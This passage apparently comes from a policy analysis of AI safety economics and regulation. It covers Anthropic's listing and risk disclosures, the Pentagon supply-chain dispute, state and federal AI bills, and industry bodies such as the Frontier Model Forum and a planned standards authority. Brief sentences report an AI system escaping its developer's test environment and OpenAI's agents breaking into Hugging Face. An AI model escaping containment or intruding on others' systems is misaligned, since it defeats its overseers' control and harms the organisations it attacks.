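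Other news may also have raised Anthropic's share price. Rumours spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Reuters then reported that it had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Four large cybersecurity companies rose by 8–12% that day, so investors were probably reacting to something other than a training schedule. The German article also mentions speculation that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. The shares were also due to join global MSCI indexes at the close, which obliges funds that track those indexes to buy them.

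Even without these complications, the rise would be hard to interpret. In his essay, Amodei announced the delay and called for a law that would slow down every frontier developer. Investors might have disliked the delay but welcomed the prospect of less competition. Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google competes with Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, rose 7.4% on the same day.

A better study would combine many announcements by several companies. If daily noise is 8%, averaging 16 unrelated safety announcements would reduce it to 2%. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) takes this approach to major AI model releases, comparing companies whose shares move most with AI to those whose shares move least. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines only a few AI events and warns that its results are no substitute for a larger study.

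Few AI developers have publicly traded shares to study. OpenAI had none when it paused training in August, and AI safety has little influence on the share prices of Alphabet and Meta. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) looks at the wider market instead, measuring how much the news covers different AI risks and whether shares that are sensitive to that coverage earn different returns. The results vary by type of risk. Peaks in coverage came mainly from news about laws and policy, including companies' voluntary safety commitments, so investors may interpret a safety pledge partly as a sign that regulation is coming.

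Anthropic's listing is weak evidence of another kind. It raised $93.5 billion even though trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its directors, so investors evidently did not consider this structure a reason not to buy. Nobody knows whether they would have paid more for a company with ordinary shareholder control.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its October 2026 prospectus to risks, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies write these sections partly to limit their liability, since shareholders who lose money will find it harder to claim that a company hid a danger it had listed. Lawyers therefore have a reason to include even unlikely risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes companies'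 disclosures of AI risk as widespread but often generic.

Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. It also warned that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These warnings imply a limit to any commercial benefit from safety spending, because a developer can lose customers over an accident at a less careful competitor.

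Safety spending is also unlikely to save developers much on insurance. A safer developer might expect to pay less for cover, but it can't get a discount on cover that insurers don't sell. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could provoke investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. The Commerce Department had already restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Reuters'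 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own warnings about the models contributed to the restrictions.

### The Pentagon dispute

The largest known political setback followed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" and, when Anthropic refused, declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

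Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of them, which applies only when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

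In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. That law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that the government did not have to show bad intent. The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The dissenting judge objected that Congress had passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

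Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force unless a court or the government changes it.

The contract's full value was slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. The designation could cost Anthropic much more in lost business from other customers, since a company that does defence work may find it simpler not to use Claude at all. Yet Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers the month after the designation. Some buyers may have admired its refusal, but the figures can't separate that effect from the popularity of its coding tools.

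### Recruiting and keeping researchers

Anthropic's history suggests that safety can have a large effect on recruitment. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first. If that was their main reason, OpenAI lost several senior employees over its approach to safety, and they founded the rival that later overtook it in business customers. But people usually start companies for several reasons, including wanting to run one.

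Amodei's account of recruits who joined because of a responsible practice supports the same conclusion, but recent departures count against it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns and later spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company in recent months, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer.

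A reputation for safety can make resignations more damaging, because it attracts people who care whether the company lives up to it. A researcher who joined for the salary has less reason to leave when the company drops a safety promise. Amodei's stories and a few public departures are not enough to establish the overall effect. Measuring it would require resignation rates for similar researchers at several companies, adjusted for pay.

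Anthropic's stock-market listing provides a partial test of whether its safety researchers stay for the money. Before the listing, employees could not freely sell their shares, so they had a financial reason to stay whatever they thought of the company's safety work. The listing terms let certain employees sell some shares from the first day and more later. If safety researchers stay after selling, money becomes a less convincing explanation.

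### Which advantages rivals can copy

Safety work that improves the product has earned the most, but a developer can't keep that advantage for long if it publishes the method. RLHF became standard practice, so it now helps a company keep up more than stand out. Rivals can also copy data protection quickly. OpenAI offered business customers use of its best models without data storage within about two months after Anthropic announced that it would keep data, and Anthropic had a competing offer on the market about three months later. The advantage may last longer with banks, whose staff need time to approve a new supplier.

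A record of keeping promises is harder to copy because it takes years to build. Anthropic weakened its record when it dropped its promise to pause. Buyers also have no reliable way to compare developers' conduct. Rivals could copy Anthropic's ownership structure only if their owners agreed to give up some control.

There is no good evidence that customers pay more for safety work that mainly protects outsiders, such as filtering out knowledge of biological weapons, so rivals have little commercial reason to copy it. Large customers could change this by requiring such safeguards in their contracts. Eight members of a financial-industry group that includes Goldman Sachs and Bank of America spent months telling Anthropic what a major bank would need in order to use its most capable models. But their requirements concerned who could hold and read the banks' data.

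## How company safety practices entered AI law

Several duties in current AI laws began as company practices, and the safety framework is the clearest example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023 and dates the first such policy to September of that year. Twelve developers, including Meta and Nvidia, eventually published one. Governments encouraged the practice before they required it, and 16 companies promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The practice was therefore already partly a response to political pressure by the time legislators copied it.

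### Europe's code of practice

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the European Union regulate the models behind products such as ChatGPT through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The EU instead passed the AI Act, which legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

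These duties are broad, so a separate code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet them. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, governments and campaigners. Its safety chapter closely resembles a company framework. A developer decides in advance how much of each risk it will accept, tests whether a model exceeds that limit and applies safeguards. Developers still propose their own limits, but the code adds outside evaluation in most cases, and they must send their frameworks and safety reports to the EU's AI Office.

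Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act. The three governments that wanted self-regulation therefore got a code that developers helped to shape, but it is backed by the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026.

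### California's two attempts

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down models under their control and hire an outside auditor every year.

Both sides of the debate pointed to companies' existing practices. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said it would require only the testing that the largest developers had already promised to do. OpenAI opposed it and wanted the federal government to set any such rules. In the week the legislature passed the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test their models before release, and Sam Altman said it was important for this to happen at the national level. The agreements were voluntary, and no federal law was ready to take the bill's place.

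Anthropic first asked legislators to soften SB 1047. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and the state to judge those plans mainly after something went wrong. Legislators accepted some of its requests, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Developers and investors had lobbied hard against the bill, and his stated reasons may not have been his real ones. But he did not argue that companies were already doing enough, so his statement gives little support to the idea that voluntary measures stopped the bill.

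Wiener tried again, and Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. Legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits that would have begun in 2030.

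The legislature wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent. Voluntary action thus helped bring about this law, much as DuPont's promise helped bring about the CFC phase-out.

SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a rule would not stop a company from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

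Holding companies to their own rules also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can be fined for missing a demanding deadline it set itself, but it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Anthropic's separate, weaker framework for SB 53 is consistent with this incentive. Mowshowitz doubts that any law requiring risk reports could stop a company such as xAI or Meta from gaming them.

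### New York, Illinois and outside verification

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the state could have overruled a company's judgement about its own product. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. The final act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

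Hochul said New York's law built on California's and set a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. New York was therefore copying a state that had itself copied company practices. Such copying makes laws consistent, but it can also spread the weaknesses of those practices, such as letting developers choose their own risk limits.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, a requirement California had dropped. This goes beyond the voluntary practice of most developers, who had hired outsiders to test particular models, usually on terms the developers negotiated themselves. Annual audits also cover periods when a developer would have preferred not to have one.

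Two other California bills concern the people who would do such checks. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify developers that met their standards. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given developers a defence in court if they were sued over harm their models caused. Developers could then have benefited legally from safety work even if their customers didn't care about it. However, the certifiers would have depended on developers for business, as auditors in Gujarat depended on factories, and people harmed by a certified model might have found it harder to win compensation.

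The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. Registration would help expose bad auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient one on the register.

### Washington's preference for self-policing

Federal politicians tried to override state AI laws before agreeing on a replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

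The administration also opposed a state bill that would have required little beyond existing practice. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, much as California does, and would have added a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told a state senate leader that it considered the bill "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The Republican who wrote it plans to bring it back. A general wish to keep states from regulating AI explains such strong opposition better than the added cost to developers, since those that sell in California already had to do most of what the bill required.

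xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). xAI's lawsuit shows that a developer can publish its own safety framework while spending money to remove a legal duty.

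By September 2026 Trump was openly praising voluntary action. After executives signed the White House's voluntary accord, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. He had also written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His opposition to regulation began long before the accord, so the accord can't have caused it, though it gave him an example to cite. On the first day of his term in January 2025 he repealed an order on AI risks, and his administration later cancelled a requirement for developers to share safety test results with the government. He cited economic growth and competition with China as his reasons.

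The accord was also worded more weakly than earlier promises. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said it lacked the specific guidelines on testing and transparency found in companies' commitments under President Biden. If companies volunteer only enough to prevent a law, we would expect them to offer less to an administration that doesn't want one. But the White House helped decide the accord's contents, so the vague wording doesn't show what the companies would have accepted.

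Eight days after the signing, Senator Maria Cantwell went further and proposed federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomed her reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology because the institute's guidance is usually voluntary and companies help to write it. The proposal may be stricter than that suggests, because voluntary guidance becomes a legal requirement in practice if auditors must confirm that a developer meets it before a model can be sold.

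Accidents seem to have influenced some politicians more than company programmes did. When Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, introduced a federal bill with colleagues in July 2026, she said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

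### What developers asked for and paid for

Anthropic has asked for stronger regulation over time. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that the company had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal of the same title, which accompanied the essay, notes that California and New York already required safety frameworks and reports on new models. It proposes that federal law add regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer.

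OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how danger would be measured or who would assess it. This emphasis suits a company that wants relief from state rules sooner than it wants federal ones. In September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The incident might have changed OpenAI's view of the danger, but it had also made some kind of law more likely, which gave the company good reason to help write it.

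Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further than either proposal. He wants risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, and mandatory tests by the government or organisations it licenses. Officials could block a model that failed, and evaluators would work inside every frontier developer. A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build better ones, and developers could not pass set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes his argument that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single careless company could put the public at risk.

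Some critics think even this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a halt, so Anthropic's support for regulation does not extend to the one rule that would end its main business. But he also gives reasons unrelated to profit, such as the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

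Meta and Nvidia have been much warier of regulation. Meta warned that SB 1047 would discourage companies from releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, and later rejected the European code. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry. Both have commercial reasons for these views. Meta has released open models, and Nvidia sells chips to developers of all kinds and has moved to buy Hugging Face, which distributes open models. But both published safety frameworks and signed the White House accord, so they object mainly to legal duties.

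Developers and their backers have funded political groups to promote these positions. Leading the Future, the group that Greg Brockman and his wife support, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up political groups for state elections, reportedly with $65 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

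The imbalance suggests that the industry as a whole wanted less regulation, though donations by investors and individual executives are not company policy. The money also did not produce a Congress that ignores the issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Many of those voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than catastrophic risk.

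### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

The FRONTIER Act is the federal bill closest to existing company practice. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft released by members of both parties in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Critics on the left and right opposed the override. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

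Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as they grow, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an annual audit.
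- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

Under the bill, the federal government, unlike California, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not satisfy the law with an empty one. The Commerce Department could suspend a model if it found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the department made a new finding.

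The table compares the bill with Anthropic's practice, California's law and the rules Amodei wants.

| Subject | Anthropic's practice | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July version | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publishes its own and can change it | Publish one and follow it | Publish one that meets federal minimums | Risk assessment before training or internal use |
| Outside checks | Invites embedded evaluators | None required | Annual audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators |
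| New models in AI research | Waits 14 days | Report internal risks to the state | Framework must cover internal use | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Stopping a model | Company decides | No power to block | Government can act on imminent catastrophic risk | Government can also block a model that lacks required safeguards |

The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that broke one rule for six weeks would owe at most $42 million. On the earlier assumptions, Anthropic might gain far more, about $780 million, by skipping a safety step and releasing a model six weeks sooner. Even the $10 million daily fine for defying an emergency order would total $420 million over the same period. Criminal penalties for wilful violations are probably a stronger deterrent, since executives can't pass a conviction on to the company.

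The bill is not law. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no further action through early September. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress takes office in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one.

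The bill will also differ from its July version, which was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws and would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers in connection with catastrophic risk. On 19 November Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, published a summary of a version that would instead set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. As of 29 November she had not released the full text.

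A September Senate draft would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Trump may veto any bill that passes. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, even if every Democrat voted to do so.

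The industry still wants a national standard that replaces state rules. At a panel on 1 December, the head of the technology trade group CCIA said inconsistent laws were especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

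### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics of Anthropic call its support for regulation an attempt to restrain competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, argues that the law Amodei wants would slow other companies and give power to evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. It also reports an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic has circulated sample legislation in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what the piece says today's leading models use. If the claim is true, the proposal would cover many more companies than California's law and would conflict with Amodei's repeated statements, which Lawfare also describes, that regulation should spare smaller developers.

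The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that it targets only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, in the words of Representative Scott Franklin (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's size thresholds support this claim. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the bill unless it modifies the model on an enormous scale, and the largest developers have the most duties.

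But a developer with more duties can still spend a smaller share of its budget on them. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million and a licensed verifier $20 million. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years needs only the audit, which takes 1.5% of its average yearly spending. One that spends $10 billion over the same period needs both, which take 0.75%. The bill therefore protects small companies, but a mid-sized challenger to Anthropic or OpenAI could still be at a disadvantage.

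The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds as computing became cheaper, which would help such challengers. The summary includes no power to lower them, even though a later model might be dangerous with less computing. Newsom objected to SB 1047 for this reason. Sparing smaller developers can therefore conflict with safety.

Open models raise a different problem because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs its own model can switch it off if the government orders it to. Developers of open models might therefore have to be more cautious before release than their closed competitors. This would help companies such as Anthropic, which keeps its weights secret, but because released copies can't be recalled, there is also a sound safety reason for stricter checks on open models. The effect on competition alone can't show why a company supports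 such a rule.

Foreign competition weakens the capture argument in one respect. Hot Air complains that Amodei's law would bind only American developers while customers turn to Chinese open models at as little as a thirtieth of the price. If so, the law would be a poor way for Anthropic to raise its prices. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and on Chinese access to data centres, which would limit this competition. He justifies them on national security grounds, but they would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

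The criticism of evaluators deserves more attention than Hot Air's speculation about their private lives, which proves nothing about their work. Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, so the verifier would depend on the company it assessed. Licensing, penalties for false statements and an annual government report on verifiers' independence would help. But the July summary includes nothing like the random assignment, central payment and surprise checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

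### What the tests of motive show

Raising rivals' costs is a weak explanation for Anthropic's support of SB 53, which the company endorsed about three weeks before it became law. The law would have done little to burden Anthropic's rivals, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, like it, already published frameworks, and smaller developers were exempt from the main duties.

Anthropic might instead have supported SB 53 to avoid something stricter. Unlike SB 1047 the year before, SB 53 did not require audits, and a mild law can satisfy the public as well as a voluntary programme can. However, Anthropic later asked Congress for audits and for powers to block models, which counts against this explanation. The explanation fits OpenAI's behaviour better. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they followed the European code or had a testing agreement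 with the federal government. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but the proposal could have allowed a voluntary agreement to replace a state requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would give Anthropic and OpenAI a larger advantage, since both already work with outside evaluators while some rivals would have to start from scratch. The capture explanation is therefore more plausible for this act than for SB 53. The best way to test that explanation is to look at details that would go against Anthropic's interests. Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law and says that complying with regulation should not protect developers from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competition or from courts would be more likely to want the kind of legal defence that SB 813 offered.

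Amodei's position on state laws is weaker evidence. In June Anthropic wanted a "surgical" override that left states free to regulate matters outside the safety functions covered by federal law, which implied that they could not regulate those functions. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. By then Democrats had won Congress and Trahan had rewritten her bill in the same way. He may have changed his mind as the danger grew, but he gave up little by agreeing with the incoming majority.

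Amodei also wants a law that would make every developer wait four to six times as long as Anthropic now does before using a new model to improve future ones. The gap between Anthropic's practice and his proposal is little evidence of motive, since any company in a race may prefer a common rule to acting alone. The rule would most hurt the developer that gains most from using its own new models in research. While Anthropic leads, it is probably that developer, and the rule would take away part of its advantage. If Anthropic fell behind, the rule would slow the company it was trying to catch, and its support would be much weaker evidence of concern for safety.

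## Industry standards bodies, embedded evaluators and antitrust law

Congress could require every developer to wait before using a new model in research. If developers agreed among themselves to do so, they might break antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. They are freer to share warnings, write common tests and invite outside evaluators, which are the main tasks of the industry bodies they have founded or planned.

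### Warnings and tests at the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, which manages the AI Safety Fund, had four founding members and added Amazon and Meta in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses that let people bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

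Members have good reason to share the first two. Suppose someone discovers a way of phrasing a request that makes one company's model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The same trick may work on other companies' models, so a warning lets them fix the problem before anyone exploits it. The company that sends the warning gives away little of commercial value and can expect warnings in return.

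Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a developer that tells its rivals what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge makes a disaster more likely. Antitrust lawyers would also worry about rivals sharing it.

Some information sharing among AI developers protects their profits as much as the public. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese groups from replicating their technology. Copied models may lack the originals' safeguards, and they also compete with the originals at a low price.

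The Forum also publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous capabilities and using outside assessors. Common methods make it easier to compare companies' results, but the guidance is only advice. The Forum doesn't license models and can't fine its members, so it has no more power over them than the chemical industry's association had over companies in its Responsible Care program.

### The planned standards authority

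Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed that the three companies are working on a standards body, but most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September, and the plan may have changed since.

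SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also define how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have made. This could be especially useful for vague commitments, such as promises of "appropriate" safeguards.

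The planners disagree about whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models, but some of the planners think it lacks the resources to do so thoroughly. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that they had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work. Extra tests would help if CAISI is short of staff, but they might also give Congress an excuse not to fix the shortage.

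The people considered for senior posts came from both parties. Possible chief executives included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science office. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. Some candidates had not yet been approached.

Few people have the necessary expertise and no connection to the companies, as the possible scientific advisers illustrate. Beth Barnes runs METR, which assesses OpenAI's models and might need SAFA's approval as an evaluator. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Either could give excellent advice, but SAFA would need rules to keep Barnes out of decisions about METR and Christiano out of decisions about OpenAI.

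It is unclear who would pay for SAFA or what it could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA can rely on its members' fees because brokers have to belong. If SAFA membership were voluntary, a developer that disliked a finding could leave and stop paying fees.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Officials then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. This condition gave the companies most opposed to regulation close to a veto over a public body, but they could not stop the three companies from setting up a private one.

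According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has reported that SAFA has already launched, but this is unconfirmed.

### Four promises at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

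1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

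The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices.

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that every signatory already did all of this. That is probably close to true for Anthropic and OpenAI, but less convincing for xAI, given its record of late or missing safety documents. The promises that companies made to President Biden in 2023 included outside testing of models. The accord also requires an outside auditor to examine the company's controls, and it makes directors responsible for what happens next. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 promises but are not among the accord's six signatories.

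No regulator can enforce the accord itself. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of its message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord does not appoint an auditor or specify a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can pick its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial.

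Existing laws may still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that advertised an audit it never had. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. Directors on a committee that receives auditors' reports would find it hard to claim they did not know about a danger.

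The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted by The Western Journal. Meta or Nvidia will find it harder to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable after promising to have them, though none of the signatories is obliged to support a law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

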